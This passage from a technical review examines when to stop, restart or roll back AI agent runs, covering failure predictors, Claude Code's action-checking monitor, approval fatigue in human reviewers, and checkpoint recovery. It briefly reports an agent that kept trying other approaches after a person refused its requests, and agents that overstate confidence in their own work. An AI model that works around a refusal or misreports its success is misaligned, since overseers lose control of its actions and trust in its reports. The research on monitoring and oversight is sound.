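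On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%. If this trend continues, alarms at the first sign of trouble will more often be unnecessary as agents improve.

Waiting a few steps before intervening would avoid many of these unnecessary alarms. It would also waste those steps when the agent doesn't recover, which is acceptable in a sandbox but not when the next step could delete a database. Duan and colleagues also trained a system to predict, as soon as an error occurs, whether the agent will fix it. Depending on the agent, the system identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent did not fix, and 70% to 72% of its alarms were right. They did not intervene in any runs, so it isn't known whether intervening only after these alarms would raise task success.

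Another way to limit disruption is to make each false alarm easy to recover from. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a language model checks risky actions before they run. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, about 55% of harmless runs with 200 independent checks would get at least one false alarm, but each false alarm usually requires only one retry.

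The system is less reliable at catching harm, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it escalates to a person.

### What repeated alerts do to people

Asking a person is the most cautious intervention, but it works only if the person reads the question. People who supervise agents answer many such questions, most about harmless actions. This can lead to approval fatigue, in which they approve requests without looking closely.

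Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands in a test environment. At one point in each session, the researchers changed the text of a request to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

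Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had little reason to worry about damaging a project that wasn't theirs, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own code. Testers who approved everything quickly may also have reached more requests, which would explain part of the decline. But even the early rate of 17% is low, so fatigue isn't the only problem, and many testers apparently weren't checking from the start.

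Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. Still, a plan gives people something to judge, which a single command often doesn't.

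*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. Because the sample includes only reports of damage, it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

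Rejecting a request doesn't always stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, one person refused several requests, only to see the agent try another approach. The person could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the limit. The study also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than trust.

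*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with every request, and finds that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. Anthropic's figures can illustrate the effect. Suppose one monitor sends every action to a person for approval, and the person rejects only 5% of the dangerous ones. A more selective monitor sends far fewer actions and misses 30% of the dangerous ones, but the person rejects 17% of the dangerous actions it does send. The selective monitor then stops about 12% of all dangerous actions, more than twice as many as the first.

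## Stopping or restarting a run early

A developer who stops a run doesn't need to consider how the agent will react to an interruption, because the agent takes no further steps. A correct alarm saves the compute that the rest of the run would have used, but a false alarm stops a run that would have solved the task. The developer can keep the saved compute or use it for a new attempt.

### When stopping pays

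Suppose an agent makes 100 runs at $1 each and 60 succeed, so each solved task costs $1.67. A monitor then stops 23 of the runs halfway through, including 20 that would have failed and 3 that would have succeeded. Each stop saves $0.50, or $11.50 in total, and the monitoring costs $0.50 for all 100 runs. Spending falls from $100 to $89. The agent now solves 57 tasks at $1.56 each, about 6% less than before.

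Liang and colleagues call this measure the cost per retained solve. Let g be the share of the execution cost that stopping avoids, m the monitoring cost as a share of the same total, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor wrongly stops. Then

new cost per solve / old cost per solve = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

Stopping a run early lowers the cost per solve only if g > m + r. In the example, 11.5% is greater than 0.5% + 5%, so stopping early lowers the cost.

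Whether saving $11 justifies losing three solved tasks depends on whether the developer has other tasks to spend it on. If there are always more tasks of the same kind, the $11 will buy about seven more solutions at the new price. If the developer needs those particular 100 tasks done, stopping early is worthwhile only when a solution is worth less than $3.67 ($11 divided by the three lost solutions).

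### StopLoss in four settings

Liang and colleagues tested their monitor, StopLoss, by replaying finished runs and cutting each one off where the monitor would have raised an alarm. They used 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 213 from the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, none of which they had used to set the thresholds:

| Agent and task set | Change in cost per solve | Successes kept | Failures caught |
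|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | −4.5% | 303 of 306 (99.0%) | 6 of 119 (5.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Verified | +0.2% | 326 of 326 (100%) | 0 of 99 (0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Pro | −24.2% | 104 of 144 (72.2%) | 30 of 69 (43.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pro | −30.6% | 98 of 107 (91.6%) | 21 of 106 (19.8%) |

The 4.5% saving on Verified came from stopping only nine runs, six of which would have failed. The 425 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna cost $28.44 in total, or about $0.07 each. Stopping the nine runs avoided about $2 of execution, or $0.22 per run, so the monitor mostly stopped unusually expensive runs. After paying $0.44 for monitoring, a developer would have saved about $1.55 and lost three solved tasks.

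In the slightly larger set of 499 runs, StopLoss correctly stopped eight failures, and three of them accounted for 66% of the execution cost avoided. Savings that depend on so few runs could easily differ on another set of tasks. On Claude's runs on Verified, the monitor never raised an alarm, so it only added its own cost.

The savings on Pro are much larger, but with GPT-5.6 Luna the number of solved tasks fell by 40, or 28%, while spending fell by about 45%. The money saved per lost solution was only about 1.6 times what a solution normally cost, so a developer who valued solutions at twice their usual cost would have been better off without the monitor. With Claude, the monitor saved about 4.3 times the usual cost for each of the nine lost solutions. Both estimates are uncertain because all the Pro tasks come from three software projects.

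Liang and colleagues aimed to stop at most 5% of successful runs. For GPT-5.6 Luna, they set the threshold on 90 successful runs from SWE-rebench, which also supplied the training data. The same threshold stopped 1.0% of successful runs on Verified and 27.8% on Pro. Successful runs were longer on Pro, with a median of 16 steps compared with 13, which gives the monitor about one more chance to raise a false alarm. One more check probably doesn't explain such a large difference, so successful runs on Pro must also have tended to get higher risk scores.

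Two other versions of the monitor, built on different open models, gave broadly similar results. One of them did save 1.1% on Claude's Verified runs, and it cut the cost per solve on Claude's Pro runs by 48.1% while keeping 83.2% of the successes.

The estimated savings also depend on prices. Liang and colleagues estimated the monitoring cost from processor time, leaving out training and idle hardware. If the true cost were 3.8 times as high, the saving on GPT-5.6 Luna's Verified runs would disappear, but the savings on Pro would remain even if it were ten times as high. They also charged full price for text that the agent's model had already processed, which many providers discount. With such discounts, stopping a run would save less.

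### Why a better predictor lost money

Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study. On Claude Sonnet 4.6's Verified runs, it caught 32 of the 99 failures and wrongly stopped only 14 of the 326 successes. Yet it raised the cost per solve by 34.7%.

The reason is the cost of its checks, which came to $127, or 44.9% of the execution cost, while stopping runs avoided only 16.0%. If the checks had been free, the same decisions would have cut the cost per solve by about 12%. The checks would have broken even at about a quarter of their actual cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks on GPT-5.6 Luna's Verified runs cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 that the runs themselves would have cost.

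On Pro, Opus 5 lowered the cost per solve by 26.5%. The study's figures imply that a run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $2 there, compared with $0.67 on Verified, so each stop saved more. The checks were also cheaper, at $0.026 each instead of $0.077. StopLoss lowered the cost per solve more, by 30.6% on the same runs, but Opus 5 caught more failures and kept 102 of the 107 successes, four more than StopLoss. A developer who cares more about solved tasks than about cost might choose Opus 5.

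Asking the agent itself for a forecast takes fewer resources. *BAGEN* (2026) describes prompting an agent to estimate how many more tokens it needs to finish within its budget, or to answer "impossible". However, Wang and colleagues, who built the coding monitor FailFast, cite *BAGEN* as evidence that such forecasts are too optimistic.

### When a fresh attempt beats continuing

Instead of giving up on a task after an alarm, a developer can start it again. A restart repeats work that has already been paid for, so the new attempt needs a better chance of success than the old one. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, derive how much better. Let E be the cost of a full attempt and S the amount already spent. Restarting brings the total to S + E, while continuing brings it to about E. If a restart succeeds with probability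 p_R and continuing with probability p_K, restarting costs less per success when

p_R / p_K > 1 + S / E

Restarting a fifth of the way through a run therefore requires a 20% higher chance of success than continuing, and restarting halfway through requires a 50% higher chance. The full formula has another term for cases where continuing takes more resources than the rest of a normal run.

Panigrahy and colleagues tested this on live runs by interrupting an agent with a temporary fault in a tool or model call. With Qwen3 30B on 30 tasks, restarting used 22% less energy per success than continuing when the fault came early, but continuing used 24% less when it came late. Restarting is less attractive in response to a forecast than to an actual fault like these, because the forecast may be wrong.

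*Continue or Restart?* tested restarts triggered by forecasts, using 147,002 recorded coding runs from four combinations of model and scaffold. A simple predictor scored each run after 20,000 tokens. The researchers then replaced the lowest-scoring runs with other recorded attempts at the same tasks. Each stopped run and its replacement shared one token limit, so under a limit of 75,000 the replacement had 55,000 left.

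Letting every run continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens than restarting some runs in all 56 variants tested at that token limit. With SWE-agent and Qwen3.5-122B, for example, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks using an average of 68,100 tokens, while restarting the lower-scoring half of the runs solved 20.7% with 69,900. Across four token limits, continuing was better in 216 of 224 variants and tied in seven. In the remaining variant, restarting gained less than 0.01 percentage points.

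In the same setting, choosing which runs to restart by score solved 2.0 percentage points more tasks than choosing them at random. Most of that gain, 1.75 points, came from restarting fewer runs of easy tasks, where an interruption wastes a likely success. Only 0.24 points came from restarting the worse attempts at a given task, so little of the gain is evidence that the predictor recognised failing runs.

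These results are strong evidence against early restarts from scratch, but they don't rule out better-timed ones. At 20,000 tokens, the predictor could barely tell apart attempts at the same task, so a fresh attempt had no better chance than the one it replaced, and in that case the formula makes every restart a loss.

Bulut found a similar advantage for continuing in mathematical reasoning. At equal token budgets, continuing a model's existing reasoning beat starting again in all nine matched comparisons, by a median of 31 percentage points. However, the comparisons used only reasoning that had already reached a point from which the model usually succeeded, so they don't show the value of continuing a typical run.

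### Restarting with the old edits

Wang and colleagues combined FailFast with a restart method, RestartSmart, that saves some of the stopped run's work. FailFast scores the run at every step from step 20 on, and each score above a threshold counts as a vote. It raises an alarm after enough votes in total or enough in a row. The researchers searched for the settings that caught the most failures within each limit on false alarms.

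With a 5% limit and no restarts, FailFast saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four agents, although it was trained only on runs by one of them, Qwen3.6-27B. On that agent, it stopped 67 of 500 runs, 16 of which would have succeeded. The share of runs that solved their task fell from 66.6% to 63.4%, and the tokens used per solved task fell by about 16%. These results are not directly comparable with StopLoss's, because Wang and colleagues set the thresholds on the same runs they used for evaluation. They report nearly identical results when they used separate runs for each, but StopLoss was tested on tasks from a different collection, which is a harder test.

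RestartSmart starts the same model on a new attempt, with a clean copy of the code and no record of the earlier conversation. The new agent can use a command to view, apply or undo the earlier attempt's edits. A note says the edits may be right, incomplete or wrong, and tells the agent to reproduce the bug before trying them. The researchers rejected written summaries of the first attempt because these tended to make the new agent repeat the same faulty reasoning.

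An alarm can arrive when the agent is halfway through a change, so RestartSmart lets the old run continue to its next edit and stops it once five steps pass without another edit. When runs were stopped immediately at the alarm, the restart failed to solve 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs, compared with 8.8% with the delay.

The largest gain came on Qwen3.6-27B with a looser limit, which let FailFast stop up to 25% of successful runs. With a 10% limit, RestartSmart did as well or slightly better on the other two agents. The table compares RestartSmart at the 25% limit with a cold restart, which starts from nothing after the same alarms and did slightly better at 10% on all three agents:

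| Agent | Solved, no monitor | Solved, cold restart | Solved, RestartSmart | Extra tokens, cold restart | Extra tokens, RestartSmart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% | 9.8% | 36.9% |

The gains over no monitor are statistically significant for all three agents. The advantage over a cold restart is significant for Qwen3.6-27B (p = 0.001) and for the three agents combined, but it could be due to chance for each of the other two.

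RestartSmart solves more tasks, but the extra solutions take many tokens. On Qwen3.6-27B, the tokens used per solved task rose by about a third. Each additional solved task took as many tokens as about eight ordinary runs, whereas the agent working alone needed 1.5 runs per solved task. That may be worthwhile for a bug that must be fixed, but it is a poor use of tokens for a developer with other tasks to attempt. The researchers did not test how many tasks the same tokens would have solved if used for full second attempts.

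### The forecast or the reused work

The results for Qwen3.6-27B make it possible to separate the value of the forecast from the value of the saved edits. FailFast stopped 194 of the 500 runs. Of these, 80 would have succeeded and 114 would have failed:

| After the alarm | Solved, of 80 that would have succeeded | Solved, of 114 that would have failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the run continue | 80 | 0 | 80 |
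| Cold restart | 58 | 23 | 81 |
| RestartSmart | 73 | 33 | 106 |

Cold restarts, which begin a task again from nothing, solved 81 tasks, almost exactly as many as the stopped runs would have. If FailFast had been picking out attempts that were going badly, their replacements should have done clearly better. The stopped runs had a success rate of 41%, compared with 67% overall, but this seems to be mostly because their tasks were hard. With the other two agents, cold restarts solved seven or eight more tasks than the stopped runs would have, so the forecasts may contain a little information about the attempt itself. The new attempts also got a fresh step limit, which could account for some of that gain.

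The saved edits account for nearly all of the improvement on Qwen3.6-27B. RestartSmart solved 25 more tasks than the cold restart. Fifteen of these came from preserving more runs that FailFast had stopped on false alarms, and the other ten came from rescuing more failures.

A likely reason is that many of the wrongly stopped runs already contained the solution. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of coding runs and tested each version afterwards. The first edit to the source code was already correct in 38% to 82% of the runs that ever produced a correct fix, depending on the model and benchmark. In their main tests, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the fix, mostly spent on checking it. A monitor that stops such a run late will often leave a finished solution for the next attempt.

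The forecast is still useful in this system because random alarms would have gone off in more successful runs, and restarting those uses tokens without solving anything new. But Wang and colleagues did not test RestartSmart with random alarms or with alarms based only on the step count. Without those comparisons, we can't tell how much the forecast adds when a restart keeps the old edits.

Work done before the first edit is valuable too. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-Coder first edited the source code a median of 60% of the way through its actions, after much reading and testing. A cold restart discards that earlier work. They resumed 223 failed runs from a point before the first edit, with a repair plan from a separate model call, and 79 succeeded. Resuming used 33% to 41% fewer of the coding agent's tokens than restarting did.

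However, keeping the whole conversation also keeps the failed steps, and *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that these reduce an agent's chance of success when it continues. RestartSmart avoids this by keeping the edits and dropping the history. But it saves only changes to files that existed at the start, so it loses any new files. *Returning to Development States* (2026) notes that saving code changes also misses installed packages, databases and running services. When most of the progress is in things that weren't saved, restarting with the old edits may be little better than starting from scratch.

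### Stopping when the work is done

Many runs continue long after solving the task, so a developer can also save money by predicting success. A perfect judge that stopped each successful run at its first correct version would have saved the 35% to 60% of steps that Cim and colleagues measured, without losing a solved task. It would also have rescued the 1% to 8% of runs in which the agent reached a correct fix and then broke it.

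Real agents can't see the tests that decide the outcome, but they can run their own. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) studied Qwen3.6-27B with mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold Wang and colleagues also used. After one of its own tests first passed, the agent ran 18 more commands, which made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80% to 87% of cases, it then submitted the code it already had.

Stopping based on the agent's own test results lost 0.3 points with mini-SWE-agent and 2.8 points with SWE-agent, where the agent more often went on to change its code. This is safer than stopping based on predicted failure because it keeps the work. If the run is stopped too early, the developer loses only the improvements the agent would still have made. It doesn't help with runs in which no test ever passes, and it would have accepted the calendar agent's wrong fix, since the agent's own tests contained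 the same mistake about time zones.

### Choosing tasks instead of stopping runs

A developer who can't afford to attempt every task can also save money by choosing which ones to attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared this with stopping runs, using the ten recorded attempts at each of 500 coding tasks by Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each replay, a policy repeatedly picked an unsolved task, drew one of its recorded runs at random and deducted that run's tokens from a budget. The aim was to solve as many different tasks as possible before the budget ran out.

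One policy ranked the tasks by how often the other model had solved them, divided by their average cost. Another, called Thompson sampling, updated its estimates as it went. For each task, it drew a plausible success rate from those consistent with the results so far, divided it by the average cost and attempted the task with the highest value. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a budget of 2 million tokens, the policies solved these numbers of tasks:

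| Policy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Attempt all tasks in turn | 53.0 |
| Thompson sampling, starting from the other model's results | 162.0 |
| Fixed ranking from the other model's results | 166.6 |
| Ranking by the agent's true success rates | 172.9 |

The researchers tested early stopping with Laguna-XS.2 and a rebuilt version of Cho and colleagues' finite-state predictor, which could end a run after five turns. They tuned the predictor's threshold on half of the tasks and tested it on the other 250. Stopping runs early without choosing which tasks to attempt solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling, depending on the budget, and did no better than attempting all tasks in turn. Adding the predictor to Thompson sampling lowered the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, which could be due to chance.

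They then simulated monitors of different quality to find how accurate one must be before stopping runs early helps. The monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. If it made most of its mistakes on hard tasks, the requirement rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. Real monitors reach 0.50 to 0.55 this early in a run.

On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, and it began to help only at 25 million. A policy with a small budget attempts only the easiest tasks, which seldom fail, so few runs are worth stopping. With a larger budget, it must move on to harder tasks, where more runs are worth stopping.

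### What replays leave out

Replaying recorded runs works well for testing a monitor that only stops runs, because the steps before the stop have already happened and the true outcome is known. It works less well for restarts. A replay can swap in another recorded attempt, but it cannot show what an agent would do with the previous attempt's edits, because no recorded run started from them. The fixed-budget comparisons therefore provide no evidence about RestartSmart, and Wang and colleagues had to run new attempts to test it.

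Several assumptions in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' replays favour policies that choose tasks. The policies knew each task's average cost in advance, calculated from the same recorded runs. They also had another model's results on the same tasks, and the two models' success rates were strongly correlated (0.86). A company receiving a new bug report has neither an average cost nor another model's results for it. On SWE-rebench, where the borrowed results came from a less similar setting, using them reduced the number of tasks Thompson sampling solved from 52.5 to 46.1.

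Counting solved tasks also rewards a policy for avoiding hard ones. A developer who has to fix a particular bug can't replace it with an easier one, and can only continue, stop or restart the run. The monitor in the replays also could act only once, after five turns, when forecasts are weakest.

Other assumptions favour stopping. When the monitor wrongly stopped a good run, the replay counted only the tokens used so far and kept the task in the pool for another attempt. In practice, the developer might need the answer quickly or might never try again. StopLoss's replays count a wrongly stopped run as a lost solution, but the cost per solve leaves out any further expense this causes. If an engineer then has to spend an hour on the bug that the agent would have fixed, that hour will cost far more than the few cents of execution saved.

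## Waiting for the failure and then retrying or undoing

A developer can wait until a run has visibly failed and then repair it, instead of acting on a forecast. If a reliable check identifies the failed runs and the developer repairs only those, the disruption rate is zero and every recovery is a gain. But the developer pays for every step the agent takes after the mistake and has to accept whatever it did to the outside world in the meantime.

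### Checking the result and trying again

The simplest repair is to check the finished result and rerun the task if the result is wrong. This requires a good check and a task that is safe to repeat. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability s and the check never erred, an agent would solve a fraction 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ of tasks within n attempts. With s = 0.3, it would solve 66% within three attempts. Real agents usually gain less, because an agent that has failed a task once is more likely than average to fail it again.

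The most direct comparison of acting early with waiting comes from Li and colleagues. They ran two published methods with two models on the web-research benchmarks described earlier (BrowseComp, BrowseComp-zh and the text part of Humanity's Last Exam):

- AUQ, from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), acts during the run, on the theory that a small early error grows as later steps build on it. When the agent's stated confidence drops below 80%, the agent stops to reflect and replan. It keeps trying until its confidence passes 80% or it runs out of steps.
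- BrowseConf-Neg waits for the answer. If the agent's final confidence is below 90%, the agent starts again from nothing, with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. It gets up to ten attempts.

Li and colleagues counted every step, including reflections and retries. With a similar number of steps, BrowseConf-Neg was more accurate than AUQ for both models on all three benchmarks, and its accuracy rose with each additional attempt. They show the accuracies only as points on a graph, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

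Part of the advantage probably comes from more accurate alarms, since stated confidence is a weak signal until the end of a run. Suppose 62 of 100 runs fail, the average rate in the study. At the average precision and recall Li and colleagues report, an 80% threshold halfway through a run would flag about 38 failing runs and 18 good ones. A 90% threshold at the end would flag about 47 failing runs and 6 good ones.

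However, the two methods differ in more than timing. AUQ prompts the agent to reflect, while BrowseConf-Neg starts a fresh attempt with a hint about which answer to avoid. Li and colleagues didn't test restarts halfway through or reflection at the end, so restarting may work better than reflecting whatever the timing. They also tested only one method of each kind, on tasks where the agent only reads and can repeat a web search without changing anything. An agent that repeats a hotel booking may reserve a second room.

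An agent's final confidence isn't always a good check either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. The agents' reviews of their finished work distinguished successes from failures less well than forecasts made before the work began. A developer therefore has to test an agent's final confidence on that agent's own tasks before relying on it.

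### What a second attempt changes

A successful retry doesn't prove that anyone fixed the original problem. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs on web tasks by three systems in which several agents work together. They then compared ways of repairing them:

| Repair | Attempts allowed | Runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole task again | 3 | 6.9% |
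| Run again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Run again with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.7% |
| Resume from a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Resume from the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Resume from a suspicious step, with specific advice | 1 | 20.1% |

To resume from a step, Luan and colleagues replayed the recorded messages and tool results up to that point, so that everything before it stayed the same. In the most successful method, a judge model looked for symptoms such as a broken constraint or a repeated action, and the agents received advice for that symptom. They tested the choice of step and the advice together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The 20.1% is a recovery rate. Every run in the test had failed, so the test could not measure how often the method would disrupt runs that were going to succeed. The recovery rate is enough for a developer who repairs runs only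 after a failed check, but one who wants to use the judge on live runs also needs the disruption rate.

Successful runs can also depend on luck. When the researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. A developer should therefore keep any result that has passed a reliable check.

Some repairs also pass the check for the wrong reason. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. A rerun produced the accepted answer, 30%, but according to its output, the answer relied on general historical patterns because the agent had not found the records.

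### Diagnosing the failure before repairing it

A diagnosis gives the agent information it can use to change its next attempt. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used simple programs as checks. One recomputed the total in the agent's answer from its tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. In 120 runs, the checks together caught 96% of the failures and flagged none of the 63 correct runs. In 120 new runs, they caught 93% of the failures and again raised no false alarms.

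Dubey then returned each of the 55 flagged runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let the agent continue from there with different instructions:

| What the agent received | Runs recovered | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% | 14.7 |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 6.4 |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% | 5.8 |
| The details of the error, with values | 36% | 8.1 |
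| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

Naming the failed check recovered 25 failures and broke no correct runs, raising the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. It was the only instruction that clearly beat a plain retry after Dubey corrected for testing several. Almost half of the detailed messages contained the right total, but they worked no better, so the agents didn't need to be given the answer.

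The warnings that Vasudev and colleagues tested were also short, but they often went to agents that were about to succeed. Dubey's checks avoided this because the tasks were simple enough for a program to verify the answer, which is true of few real tasks.

Retrying cannot fix some failures. In a separate test with planted failures, Dubey found that retries fixed only runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, and four out of five of those. When a tool was broken, the retry received the same broken result. The benefit in the other runs was an earlier stop, with looping agents ending at step 10 instead of step 30. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends classifying a failure before responding. Temporary errors get a limited number of retries, persistent ones get a substitute method, and the rest go to a person.

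If no check identifies the problem, a developer can search for it by experiment. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes replacing one step of a failed run at a time and re-running everything after it. A step is responsible if replacing it turns the failure into a success. This requires an environment that the developer can repeatedly reset to an earlier state.

A correct diagnosis may not lead to a valid repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) tested language models on repairing faults in software made up of many small services. After correctly identifying the faulty service and the type of fault, models chose an invalid repair 59% to 75% of the time without reference material and 40% to 62% of the time with it. Choosing a repair takes more detailed knowledge than diagnosing the fault, such as which conditions must hold before an operation can run.

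*AgentTether* (2026) warns that even with repair advice, an agent may drift back to its old actions during the new attempt. Its system turns a diagnosis into guidance on specific behaviour, and Dubey reports that it repaired 59% of failed tasks in a simulated bank. To guard against unreliable advice, *Sentry* checks whether the agent recovered and saves the advice for future use only if it did.

### Returning to a saved state

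Rolling back a run requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of both the agent's context and its environment. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves one each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system restores the files and the conversation, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

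The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. GPT-5.4 solved 62.2% of them when it always continued from its current state and 87.8% when it could rewind. With rewinding, the success rate fell to 43.9% if the system did not restore the files, 51.2% without the notes, and 65.9% if the failed steps stayed in the conversation. The first two rates are lower than the 62.2% achieved without rewinding, so a partial rollback can be worse than no rollback.

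In a more controlled test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 failed runs and tried both rewinding and continuing on each one. Rewinding rescued 15 runs and continuing rescued 4. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent solved 74 with rewinding, 70 by continuing and 63 by restarting with notes from earlier attempts.

Restarting did worst on Terminal-Bench, although it had worked well in web research. This is probably because restarting discards only searches in web research but also discards finished work in engineering. In one task, a badly configured command overwrote files that the agent was supposed to preserve. An agent that restarted 26 times kept losing its completed repairs and never met every requirement. The agent that rewound to just before the command kept its repairs and finished the task.

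In the 82-task benchmark, these agents had no overall limit on steps or tokens, and after each submission they learned which requirement they had failed first. Without such unusually good feedback, an agent might not realise that it should rewind. The calendar agent from earlier sections, for example, would have seen no reason to rewind because its own tests passed.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, add a reviewer model for problems the agent overlooks. The reviewer rates the urgency ρ from 0 to 1, and the number of steps until its next review is

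L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

With limits of 5 and 15 steps, an urgency of 0.8 leads to another review after 7 steps. If the reviewer decides to roll back, the system looks for the latest checkpoint without the problem. For the calendar run, that would be just before step 12. The agent should keep the lesson to check the time zone but forget that its tests pass, because the restored code no longer contains those tests. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives.

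A checkpoint can restore only what it contains. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that resetting an agent's files but not its running processes leaves the two inconsistent. A rollback can also destroy other people's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) restored a file to its state before an agent's edit, which also erased a later edit by someone else. When the two edits were in different paragraphs, a merge that used the saved copy removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, but overlapping edits needed a separate decision.

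### Reversing an action's effects

Restoring a checkpoint can't undo a sent email or a payment. The usual remedy is a compensating action, such as a refund. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that work this way. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure, since later actions may depend on earlier ones. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions for a separate undo agent.

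Compensation is less dependable than restoring a file. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that a compensating action needs its own permissions, can fail, and may not reverse every consequence. An error message doesn't prove that an action had no effect. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that retries will pay twice, so it has to find out what happened before retrying.

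*Cordon* (2026) describes another approach, a system that holds back external effects until it has validated the whole task, then releases them together. This works for a summary email at the end of a task, but not when the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an agent can undo an action exactly only if a full record of the previous state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sorted 536 agent tools into five levels of reversibility. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 115 (57%) fell into the least reversible level.

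These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, the review matched the draft on 75, gave a less reversible rating to 67 and gave a more reversible rating to 6. Counting tools doesn't measure how often agents use each one. Still, many common tools can take actions that a rollback can't undo.

### Using forecasts to decide when to save

Forecasting and recovery can work together. Long before language-model agents, engineers had to decide how often a supercomputer should save its work in case of a crash. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in each crash. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* calculates the best interval between saves with and without a failure predictor.

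Let C be the time it takes to save, T the interval between saves and μ the average time between crashes. Saving uses a share C/T of the time. A crash loses half an interval of work on average, which is a share T/(2μ). Ignoring the time needed to restart, the total waste is

C/T + T/(2μ)

and it is smallest when T = √(2μC).

A predictor with recall r warns of a share r of the crashes early enough for an extra save just beforehand. Only the other crashes then lose much work, so the second term shrinks to (1 − r)T/(2μ) and the best interval becomes

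T = √(2μC / (1 − r))

Suppose a machine crashes once a day (1,440 minutes) and takes 10 minutes to save. Without a predictor, it should save every √(2 × 1,440 × 10) ≈ 170 minutes, and it wastes about 12% of its time. With a predictor that catches 75% of crashes, it should save every 339 minutes. If half of the alarms are false, it wastes about 7% of its time, including the extra saves that alarms trigger. The formula is an approximation that holds only when the time between crashes is much longer than the time it takes to save and restart.

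False alarms do little harm here because each one only triggers an extra save. The machine can also ignore an alarm when little work is unsaved. With precision p, an alarm on t minutes of unsaved work protects p·t minutes on average, so saving is worthwhile only if t is greater than C/p, which is 20 minutes in the example. Even if only 10% of alarms were right, the total waste would be about 10%, still less than without a predictor. False alarms do much more harm when a monitor stops an agent's run, because they can end a run that would have solved the task.

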